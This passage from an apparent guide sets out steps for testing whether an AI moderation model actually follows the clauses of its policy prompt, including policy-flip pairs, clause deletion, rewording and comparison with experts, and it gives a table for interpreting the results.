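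2. **Measure the noise.** Run the current policy several times on the same cases. Count refusals and unreadable answers as failures.
3. **Flip the policy.** Use about 200 pairs, including new bans as well as new permissions, and keep them away from anyone who edits the prompt or trains the model. If the model gets 160 pairs right, the 95% range is about 74% to 86%.
4. **Remove clauses.** Delete the violated clause, then put it back and delete an irrelevant one.
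5. **Reword and reorder.** Have people confirm that each new version means the same.
6. **Compare the model with experts and past reviewers** on cases where they disagree, in both directions.

If the prompt contains precedents or worked examples, the platform should repeat the flip test without them. Xiao and Cai gave models 69 bankruptcy problems along with intermediate amounts from a published benchmark, but some of the amounts were wrong. One model solved 50 problems when given those amounts, 68 when given corrected amounts and all 69 when given none. An outdated precedent could mislead a moderation model in the same way.

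The results are most informative in combination:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts often disagree about the changed policy | The wording is unclear | Clarify the clause before judging the model |
| Few correct flips, steady under rewording | The model neglects the text | Use the sixth step to see whether it follows past practice or a general notion of harm |
| Obeys new permissions but misses unusual bans | It flags only what already looks harmful to it | Send cases under those bans to people |
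| Many flips, but also when only an unrelated clause changes | It reacts to tone, or its answers are noisy | Compare with the repeat runs |
| Correct flips, unstable under rewording | It uses the text but depends on the layout | Fix the layout and retest after every edit |
| Passes the first five steps, agrees with reviewers in the sixth | Past practice fills a gap in the prompt | Check that the prompt includes the full definition |
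| Passes everything | It follows the clauses in the test | Add the untested clauses, and repeat when the model changes |

The platform should break the results down by clause and by language. Suppose a model gets 95% of the pairs right for each of nine clauses and 5% for the tenth. If every clause has the same number of pairs, the model averages a respectable 86%, even though it almost never follows the tenth clause.
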